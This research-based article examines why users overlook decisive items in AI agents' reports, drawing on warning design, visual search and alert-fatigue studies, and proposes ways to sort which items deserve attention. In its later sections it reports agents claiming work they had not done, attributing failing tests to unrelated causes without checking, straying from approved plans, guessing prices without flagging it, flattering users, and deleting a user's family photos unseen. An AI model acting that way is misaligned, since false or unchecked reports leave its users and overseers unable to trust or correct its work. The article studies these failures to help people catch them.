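# How users miss decisive information in the output of AI agents, and how to make them notice it

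## Why people overlook information that is in front of them

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands and visiting websites. At the end it gives its user an account of the work, which is often long, and most of it requires no response. Occasionally the account contains a decisive item, which is a line that should change what the user does next, because the agent deleted something, guessed at something or left something undone. A user has registered the item once they have noticed it, read it and understood it well enough for it to affect their decision. Research on agent users dates only from 2025 and 2026, but psychologists have studied for decades how people miss plain information on product labels, X-ray images and control panels, so this section starts with that older work.

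In a constructed case, the customer-file example, a user asks an agent to merge 4,000 customer records. The agent does so and returns a 900-word report of 20 items. In item 14, it notes that it deleted 212 undated records, which can be recovered for seven days. The report is accurate and complete. If the user needs the deleted records, what has to happen before they restore them?

### From the report to the restored records

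The standard explanation among researchers who study warnings is the Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and others developed in the 1990s for labels and safety signs. *Preface to the Special Issue*, by Mayhorn and Wogalter, describes the model as a source sending a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver first switches attention to the message. Processing then continues through the maintenance of attention, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation, and may end in behaviour.

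In the customer-file example, the source is the agent. If the agent had written that it "tidied incomplete entries", the message would have failed at the source, and even careful reading would not have told the user about the deletion. The channel covers both the medium and the sense through which the message arrives (Siswandari and Xiong, 2015, *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility*). Item 14, for example, might be in a log file while the user sees only a notification that the job is done.

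Attention comes next, and it has two parts. First, the user has to switch attention to item 14. A user who has read four items, seen that the merge worked and opened the new file may not do so. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) puts getting noticed and attended to first among a warning's requirements. Second, the user has to maintain attention long enough to take in the sentence. Someone who notices "212 records" and moves straight on to item 15 has switched attention without maintaining it.

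Users can misunderstand a message without realizing it. They may read "undated" as "outdated", or assume that the deletion only removed duplicates, as a merge normally does. They may also understand the deletion but not know how to reverse it. Finally, they must remember to act before the deadline. A user who plans to restore the records on Friday but forgets until the ninth day, after the deadline, can no longer recover them.

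The remaining stages are beliefs, motivation and behaviour. At the beliefs stage, the user may assume that the agent had a good reason, or that records without dates are worthless. At the motivation stage, the user may agree that the records matter but have a mailing to send in ten minutes. At the behaviour stage, the user may try to restore the records but pick the wrong backup or lack the necessary permission. Cranor adapted C-HIP to computer security in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* and made capability a separate component, having observed that people are sometimes blamed for failing at tasks they could not have done.

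Cranor offers the framework as something close to a checklist and warns that people may skip or repeat steps. That is the right way to use it, since nobody has shown that people process warnings in exactly this order. The stages are useful because they divide "the user ignored the warning" into several distinct failures that need different fixes.

### Why one weak stage limits the whole

Any stage can be a bottleneck at which processing stops, as Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, point out. Some arithmetic makes the consequence clearer. Suppose that 60% of users notice item 14, that 70% of those who notice it read it properly, that 90% of those who read it understand it, and that 80% of those who understand it act. (The last figure lumps together beliefs, motivation and behaviour.) These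 numbers are purely illustrative. The share of all users who restore the records is then

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30.

So about 30% of users act, although no single stage looks disastrous. If the designer rewrites item 14 so that every reader understands it, the share rises to about 34%. If the designer instead leaves the wording alone and raises noticing from 0.6 to 0.9, the share rises to about 45%. Improving one stage multiplies the total by the ratio of that stage's new value to its old one, which is 1.5 for noticing but only about 1.1 for understanding. As long as noticing stays at 0.6, 40% of users will end up without their records even if every other stage is perfect.

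The figures can be multiplied only because each is conditional on the stage before it. The 0.7 is the chance of reading among users who have noticed the warning, not among all users. A louder warning may change these rates, because the additional people who notice it may be in more of a hurry than those who would have noticed anyway. If these additional users act at half the rate of the others, the total is about 38% instead of 45%. Because the rates may change in this way, only a test with users can confirm the forecast.

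### Attention fixed on something else

People can miss a sentence on a page open in front of them partly because of inattentional blindness, the failure to perceive something in plain view because attention is on another task. In the best-known experiment, Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, had people watch a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. Of 192 observers, 46% did not notice. Fewer people noticed when the counting task was harder, 45% with two separate counts compared with 64% with a single count.

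Shyness about reporting something so odd does not explain why observers failed to mention it. Simons and Chabris asked them up to four increasingly pointed questions, the last being whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) cross the screen. Only one person who had missed the event on the first question reported it on a later one. However, *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) describes evidence of some awareness in people who did not knowingly see the object. This changes little for the customer file, since a user needs more than a dim awareness of item 14 to go looking for a backup.

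Experts can also miss things in plain view, even in their own field. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in stacks of CT slices, which are X-ray cross-sections of the chest. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla into a handful of the slices, and only four of the radiologists noticed it. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, which recounts the study, cites evidence that skilled basketball players spot the gorilla in the original video more often than novices do. But it also finds that expertise can increase the blindness, seemingly because experts focus on the places where they know to look.

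The closest match to reading an agent's report is an experiment with written radiology reports. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four of these reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. In the body of one report, they had inserted an out-of-place line between two sentences about bones. Half the physicians received a stock phrase from an eye examination, "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light." The other half received a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." Of the physicians who received the *Doctor Who* line, 75.0% noticed it, compared with 21.7% of those who received the eye examination phrase.

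The true rates may be somewhat higher, since a physician could have noticed the line and not mentioned it. Physicians might also have been quicker to spot a line that was relevant to a patient's treatment, which neither of these was. Still, the gap between the two versions is large, and item 14 is much more like the eye examination than the television quotation, because it has the same length, tone and typeface as items 13 and 15.

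The physicians noticed the outlandish sentence, which seems to conflict with the basketball video, where people were more likely to notice the gorilla if it resembled what they were watching. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those following the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. The two results are compatible if people notice things that either match what they are looking for or differ sharply from their surroundings. A user checking whether the names merged correctly is looking for names, and item 14 neither matches that search nor stands out from the text around it.

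Users can also look directly at a line and still miss the information in it. *Attention design* (Wood, Cox and Cheng, 2006) reviews experiments in which people picked up coloured blocks in virtual reality and sorted them by colour. When a block changed colour in mid-air, many people put it where its old colour belonged. They were looking at the block the whole time, but by then they were attending to where it should go.

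### Stopping after the first find

Even users who look for problems may miss some after finding the first. Radiologists have known since the 1960s that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss a second, an effect they named satisfaction of search. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that it can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology.

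The term "satisfaction of search" comes from the theory that readers feel satisfied after finding one abnormality and stop looking. For a long time the evidence for this was mixed, partly because total reading time often did not change. A study of chest CT scans by Kevin Berbaum and colleagues shows that the total can hide a change in where readers spend their time. The researchers added a conspicuous artificial nodule to half of a set of scans that already contained a real abnormality. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, so the total hardly changed.

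*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which recounts that study, provides better evidence that people stop searching early. The researchers hid faint, half-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest and asked 60 lay people, and later a smaller group of radiologists, to find them all at an average pace of 30 seconds per picture. Each key picture had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face, or both. People found the hard face less often when the easy one was also there, and this effect was largest among those who stopped searching soonest after finding the easy face.

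Early stopping is probably not the only reason people miss a second target. Adamo and colleagues describe two other explanations with experimental support. Finding the first target may lead people to look for similar ones, or it may occupy attention and working memory that they need to find the second. In one experiment they review, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared as soon as they found it, which fits the idea that the first target occupies memory. There is also some dispute about the size of the effect. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* objects to the usual practice of counting only the trials in which people found the easy target first, and cites a radiology study in which the effect was not statistically significant across all cases.

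In the customer file, a small, obvious problem near the top of the report could keep the user from reading on. If the user sees at item 3 that some telephone numbers have the wrong format and fixes them, they may naturally feel finished, because they have checked the agent's work, found a fault and dealt with it. The decisive item is still eleven items further down.

### Rare targets

Most agent reports contain nothing the user must act on, and this alone makes the exceptions harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner studied the effect of rare targets in 2005 with a mock baggage search in the laboratory. When the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments found the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence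 visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found the same problem in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

A radar operator can miss a rare blip by glancing away, but in screening the image stays up until the expert chooses to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes. A written report stays in view too, so brief exposure doesn't explain why readers miss rare information in it. Rarity seems to change how people search. People who keep answering "nothing here" get faster at giving that answer, and sometimes give it before they have looked properly. Their minds also wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues,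 2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason they missed the rarer targets.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms, in which people reported a target that was not there.

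A more reliable agent is still worth having. In the baggage experiment, targets became fifty times rarer while the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number of missed targets per thousand bags fell by a factor of about twelve. But a user who has read fifty harmless reports is less likely to notice the deletion in the next one than a user who finds something wrong every other day. Users may also have a higher miss rate than the participants in the experiment, who knew that their job was to search.

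### Trust in a machine that usually works

People miss rare targets even when no machine has done the work for them. When a machine has done it, they may also stop checking because they rely on the machine, which researchers call automation complacency. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured this in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to step in whenever the system missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four fifths when it varied.

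When the participants had nothing to do except watch for engine faults, they were good at catching the ones the system missed, whichever system they had. They became complacent when other work competed for their attention. People use agents largely to free themselves for other work, so the typical reader of item 14 is closer to the busy participants than to the idle ones. However, the participants were in a flight simulation, not reading a text report, and they had to catch faults as they happened, whereas the owner of the customer file has seven days.

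### Not noticing and not caring

All four causes concern users who never took the information in, but other users take it in and still do nothing. An observer can't easily tell the two apart, because either way the 212 records are gone after a week. Cranor distinguishes them by asking whether the user noticed the message, understood it, believed it and wanted to act on it. Computer security research provides good evidence that users fail to notice information. In one eye-tracking study that Cranor cites, most people visiting secure websites did not look for the browser's lock icon. But Cranor also describes users who understand a warning and dismiss it, because it has been wrong before or because they mind a delay to their work more than the risk.

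The physicians in the *Doctor Who* experiment also showed the second kind of failure. Of the 43 who spotted the planted line, only one wrote that they would contact the radiology department about it, while another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face.

Larger type may help a user who skipped item 14, but it won't help one who read it and assumed that the agent knew best. If the designer enlarges every such line, the larger type may stop helping even the first user because of habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition. A third user reads item 14, knows that the undated records are test entries from an old system, and leaves them deleted. This user noticed the decisive item and made a sound decision, but a designer who counts only restored records would treat that decision as a failure of the warning.

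## What users of AI agents miss, and how often

In the customer-file example, users can lose their 212 records without deciding to give them up. The agent's report may omit the decisive item, or users may overlook it, or notice it but misjudge it. Studies of agents rarely count these three failures separately, but most give enough detail to tell them apart.

### A guessed ticket price

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft tool whose agent operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. The tool shows a detailed trace, a record of the agent's work that includes its plan, every action, its reasons, screenshots and summaries of groups of actions. The final answer follows the trace. The participants all worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents,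 but not with this one. The researchers had them run three tasks at once to encourage multitasking.

One task for the agent was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the shopping cart. Another was to save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to an alphabetized file. The third was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits to the Seattle Aquarium in a year. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, the outcome was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

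These figures count wrong outcomes for the person and the agent together, so they are not miss rates. They depend on how often the agent erred as well as on how often the person failed to notice. A person could also notice an error and still end up with the wrong answer, as happened at the aquarium.

The saving is the cost of daily tickets for four visits minus the cost of the passes. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. If it guessed $3 too much for a child's daily ticket, the saving for that child would be $12 too high, and the final figure would not look wrong. Three of the six users noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. With only six runs, the share who noticed is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 88%.

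The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residents could get their own prices. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers did not count this assumption as an error unless the participant had specified otherwise, so a stricter count would have been worse. Prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. No agent could have known which the user wanted. The decisive information was that the agent had made a choice that belonged to the user, and it did not draw attention to this.

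In the one failed pizza order, the user did read the log. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. Closer reading would not have helped, because the log itself was wrong.

Other participants noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and called the list "probably good enough". That may be a sound decision, like leaving old test entries deleted. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." This looks more like misjudgement, since the whole answer depended on the prices. All three failures occurred among these 12 people, but a count is available only for the unnoticed estimates. Nine of the 12 complained that the trace was verbose, repetitive or hard to make sense of, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues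 then designed shorter displays.

### Errors that pass the tests

The pizza buyer could have found the mistake by glancing at the cart. Errors in code are often harder to see, because they may show up only when the user runs the code on just the right example. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle such errors, starting with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI.

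Many of the interviewees deliberately skipped checks when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had been doing well. One said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if it consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix what had not worked. Others realized only afterwards that they had stopped checking. For one of them, finding that an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Interviews can only reveal lapses that people eventually discovered, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they knew where the errors were.

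Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could also run a set of checks, which the code had to pass before they could move on. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

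Each participant did two rounds of three tasks, with one task per condition in each round. In the no-defect condition, the agent's code was correct. In the silent-defect condition, it contained an error that no failed test or error message revealed. In the visible-failure condition, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. After the first round, participants saw how they had done.

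Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. The rate varied greatly between tasks, but their average confidence hardly changed.

| Task | What the silent defect did | Found and fixed | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merged back-to-back classes too | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended several classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
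| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total up members' bills | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The 39% is therefore an average over six errors the researchers chose, and six others could have given a very different number. It would be a mistake to quote it as the rate at which programmers catch agents' errors.

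The 43 failures fall into five groups. In six, the participant relied only on the compulsory checks. In 23, they added generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. In the last four, they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

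The billing task shows why generic checks fail. The defective code ignored refunds, so any example without a refund gave the right total, even a sensible test with a cancelled charge. To expose the defect, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and notice that the total was not zero. Nine of twelve people resolved this defect, perhaps because anyone who thinks about bills soon thinks of refunds. People are less likely to think of checking what happens when one class ends at the exact minute the next begins.

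Five of these failures are plainly cases of misjudged information, rather than absent or unnoticed information. In the 34 failures that ended before any test that would have revealed the defect, the decisive information was absent from the passing checks, but the faulty line of code was in the editor. Whether the information counts as absent or unnoticed depends on whether the reader could learn anything from that line, and a beginner can learn very little from it. The six beginners resolved about 17% of their silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents, as opposed to programming, made no measurable difference.

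### Confidence, time and the effect of a visible failure

Participants mostly did not know that they had failed. After each task, they rated their confidence that their solution met all the requirements, and in 79% of the failures they answered 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their first-round results did not make their confidence more accurate in the second. A designer will therefore learn almost nothing about a report by asking users whether they feel sure.

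Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better. Their ratings averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they resolved. A rating is informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call themselves thorough whatever they do.

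Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Slower checking may catch more errors, but the longer time also includes repairing the defect and testing the repair. Participants who resolved a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, which would fit with reading and thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably predicted who would succeed.

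The resolution rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but they recognized the defect more often in the second. One participant, who had felt sure of all three tasks but failed one, concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". Outside a laboratory, users don't have their work marked after three tasks, so the first-round rate is probably closer to the rate in ordinary use.

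Does an obvious failure make users more careful with the agent's next piece of work? Overall, the rate was 39% for silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% for those that came after one. Dissanayake and colleagues then split the later tasks by what came in between. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24, or 50%. When a correct task intervened, they resolved 1 of 11, or 9.1%. (These add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so one of the paper's counts seems to be off by one.)

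This suggests that a visible failure makes people more alert, and that a single correct task is enough to make them relax again. But the 9.1% comes from one success in eleven tasks by six people. The group is so small because only one of the six possible orders of the three conditions puts a correct task between the visible failure and the silent defect. The 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 41%, even if the eleven tasks are treated as independent, which is generous because most participants contributed two.

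The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the size of the drop is another reason for doubt. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, its level before any visible failure, but it fell much further. Either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were to begin with, or the low rate among these six people was due to chance. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, and a larger experiment could settle the question fairly cheaply.

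### What developers check instead

The tasks in the experiment were short enough for a participant to read all of the code. Professional developers often receive far more than they can read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 about how they cope. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the authors. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was working. They did most of their checking afterwards, and much of what they checked was something other than the work itself.

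Developers often agree on a plan with the agent in advance, and many checked that plan. Several then treated a sensible plan as good evidence of sensible work. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." But agents sometimes depart from plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct from Reddit posts, and 11.5% of them concerned an agent that strayed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved.

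Developers also relied on tests, since reading test results is much quicker than reading code. This habit lets silent defects through. One participant in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment said of the tests and checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Among 1,030 usable records of agents repairing code, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 confirmed silent failures, about one in six. The tasks came from two collections focused on security, so the share may be quite different for other work.

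Another shortcut was to skim the agent's explanations and summaries for anything odd. One developer compared the changes with the reasons given for them and was satisfied that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". This check can expose contradictions, but it can't reveal that the agent misunderstood the task if its changes and explanations are consistent with each other.

Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they did not know the technology. One shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". The danger was that they could misjudge code they had read attentively, because they could not tell a good line from a bad one.

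Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary when there is more work than anyone could inspect in full. That seems fair, and the developers did not apply them to everything. One let agents "run wild" on demonstrations that would never go into use, while another read and approved every line of serious software. The interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed, because they recorded only what the developers said they did. They do explain why even a conscientious user can miss an item. If the decisive item is in the code and the user is reading the test results, making it more prominent in the code will not help much.

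### Polished results and endless logs

Work that looks finished may also discourage users from checking it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used an AI classifier to record whether users showed each of 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of these conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in the others. The share who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher, and the share who specified a format was 14.5 points higher. But they questioned the result less. The share who pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower, the share who checked facts was 3.7 points lower, and the share who asked Claude to explain its reasoning was 3.1 points lower.

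One explanation is that people treat work that looks finished as finished. Anthropic mentions two others: facts may matter less in these tasks, as when someone designs a screen layout, and users may check the work elsewhere, for example by running the code. The last possibility makes it hard to read the figures as a measure of carelessness, because testing a program outside the chat is often the best way to check it. The data show that users voiced fewer doubts in the chat, which could lead them to miss things or could be harmless. They don't show whether anyone missed anything, because they include no known errors in the AI's output.

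Agents usually work for a long time before they deliver a result, and users differ in whether they want to see that work. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, studied 31 people who had never used an agent. They gave them two commercial ones, OpenAI's Operator and a general-purpose agent called Manus, and had them plan holidays, make slides and budget a $2,000 stipend. Some wanted to follow along but could not, because the text went by too fast and the important milestones were buried in identically formatted paragraphs. One participant said of the output, "It's just non-stop spewing." Several others ignored pages of logs entirely because they cared only about the result.

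The people who wanted to follow the work clearly missed information that was in the logs. The logs also caused needless worry. One participant read "scrolling down" and "clicking element" and wondered whether the agent was malfunctioning, when it was only describing ordinary steps. Newcomers who can't tell ordinary steps from problems may well waste attention on the ordinary steps.

Besides getting too much text, participants sometimes got no message when they needed one. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and many Operator users did not realize that anything had gone wrong, because Operator generally froze without an error message. They blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Cutting the logs would address the complaints about volume but leave the freezing unexplained.

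### Errors that the agent never reports

An agent cannot report an error that it has not detected. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents by having them extend software in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed its earlier error. It did notice in 50 stages, and repaired the error in 34 of them. Users of these agents would usually have received a report that lacked the decisive item, and a better layout would not have fixed that.

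*FeatureArc* also found that agents often give users an unchecked reason to ignore a failing test. In 367 stages, the work ended with a test still failing, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this in only 23 of the 321, by running the same test on the code it had started from. The agent's reason may be correct, but a user who accepts it without checking could misjudge a failure they have noticed.

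Agents also report work they have not done. This was the subject of 10.3% of the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected. One user later discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and they exclude problems that users never discovered.

Users also fail to recall many of the agent failures they have experienced. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 gave a specific case that qualified. When shown written scenarios instead, participants recognized many more. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about an agent being excessively flattering or apologetic had experienced it, although none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. A company that asks its users what went wrong will hear about a small and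 unrepresentative share of the failures.

Participants also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across 23 types, they tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). If they are right, users are more likely to miss serious failures than minor ones. But these ratings are opinions about scenarios, not observed misses, and people may rate a failure as more serious because they think they would not notice it.

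*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department for A$440,000, and an outside academic found invented references in it only after it was published. Lovable, a tool that builds applications from a user's description, wrote a login check that blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

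The incident most similar to the customer file involved Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, which a user had asked to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared, when the information came too late to prevent the loss. Wang and colleagues class this as a lack of visibility during the work.

The figure of 152 out of 695 (22%) does not measure how often users fail to notice errors, because an incident enters a public database only after somebody has found the error and somebody else has thought it worth reporting. The Deloitte report, for example, would have counted as a success if the academic had not looked up its references.

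## Deciding which items deserve the user's attention

The agent in the customer-file example reported the deletion, item 14, but gave it the same prominence as the 19 other items. Somebody has to decide which items matter before a designer can move them or print them in bold. Whether an item is decisive depends on what the user would do about it. Neither the designer nor the agent knows that in advance, but they can ask four questions about each item instead.

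### Sorting the customer file

- Is the action irreversible, or reversible only until a deadline?
- Does it depart from what the user asked for?
- Does it rest on an assumption that the user might reject?
- Did the agent leave something undone, or fail to find something?

An item is a candidate if the answer to any of the questions is yes. The next step is to name something the user might do about it, such as restoring a file or correcting a figure. Erasing an agent's own temporary files is irreversible, but no user will want them back, so that item can stay in the body of the report. The remaining candidates go in order of how much the user could lose and how soon.

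For the deletion, the answer to three of the four questions is yes. The user has only seven days to undo it. The user asked for a merge, which does not include removing customers. The agent also seems to have assumed that a record without a date was worthless, which the user may know to be false. The agent can also easily name an action the user can take, which is to restore the 212 records.

Suppose that most of the other 19 items describe the merge. The agent opened the files, matched customers by account number as instructed, combined the duplicates, put the columns in order and saved the result. The user asked for all of this and can redo it from the original files, so none of these items is a candidate. That leaves the user three items to consider instead of 20: the deletion, item 3 and item 17. Item 3 is about some telephone numbers in the wrong format, which the agent left as they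 were. Item 17 is about customers with two postal addresses. The agent kept the address entered later, which might be a holiday address. Both items can wait longer than a week, so they rank below the deletion.

An agent should list only some of its assumptions, because every piece of work rests on more of them than anyone would want to read. An assumption belongs on the list if a different choice would change the result and a fair number of users would make that choice. When the agent priced the aquarium passes, its assumption that the family lived outside Washington State met both conditions.

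Nobody has tested these four questions as a set. Studies of agents provide some evidence for the last two, and a good deal of evidence from medicine shows what happens when a system flags too much.

### The cost of flagging too much

When decisive items are rare, flagging anything that could possibly matter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 items are decisive, and that the items fill 50 reports like the one on the customer file. A filter flags 9 of the 10 decisive items and 10% of the 990 harmless ones, or 99 false alarms. The user receives 108 flags, about two per report, and about 8% of them matter. If the designer cuts the false-alarm rate to 1% and the filter still catches 9 decisive items, the user receives about 19 flags, or two for every five reports, and about 48% of them matter.

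Catching more of the decisive items does much less for the user's opinion of the flags. If the filter caught all 10 but still flagged 10% of the rest, the share that mattered would rise only from 8.3% to 9.2%. In general,

share of flags that matter = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of items that are decisive, c is the filter's catch rate and f is its false-alarm rate. When p is small, nearly all items are harmless, and even a low false-alarm rate applied to so many items produces a lot of flags.

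The 1% used for p is invented, and in some fields the true figure is lower. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues had pharmacists review more than 2,000 patient charts from five Australian hospitals. The pharmacists identified 37,229 potential drug interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) harmed the patient. At that rate, only about a third of the flags would be correct, even with the better of the two filters.

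Users also react differently to false alarms and to misses. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020) reviews research on alarms for the US Federal Aviation Administration. People who distrust an alarm because it gives false alarms tend to ignore it, whereas people who distrust it because it misses things tend to check the underlying data. An agent's user who learned that the flags were incomplete might therefore go back to reading whole reports, which is slow but safe. A user who learned that most flags were harmless might stop reading them. In an extreme case cited in the review, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig worked for a year with a gas alarm inhibited so that false alarms would not wake people at night, which contributed to the disaster.

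False alarms do not always have this effect. Ruskin and colleagues also describe a study that found no strong evidence that air traffic controllers responded slowly or failed to respond to alarms, despite many false alarms. The controllers had often dealt with the danger before the alarm sounded. But they were watching the traffic continuously, and people use agents so that they don't have to watch the work being done.

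### What hospitals learned from drug alerts

Hospitals have tried both heavy and light flagging on a large scale. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software compares it with the patient's other drugs and known allergies, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of alerts about interactions between drugs, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

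Overriding an alert can be the right decision, for example when a doctor knows that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The type of alert explains some of the variation. In one study of outpatients, experts approved of 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of the overrides of interaction alerts. The setting also matters. In a study in intensive care, experts approved of 82% of the overrides of interaction alerts.

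A high override rate could therefore mean that doctors are ignoring good alerts or correctly dismissing bad ones. Researchers often treat the rate as a measure of alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts after seeing too many. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported inappropriate overrides and only one said how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. Changes in the override rate within a single hospital are more informative, because the doctors and patients stay roughly the same.

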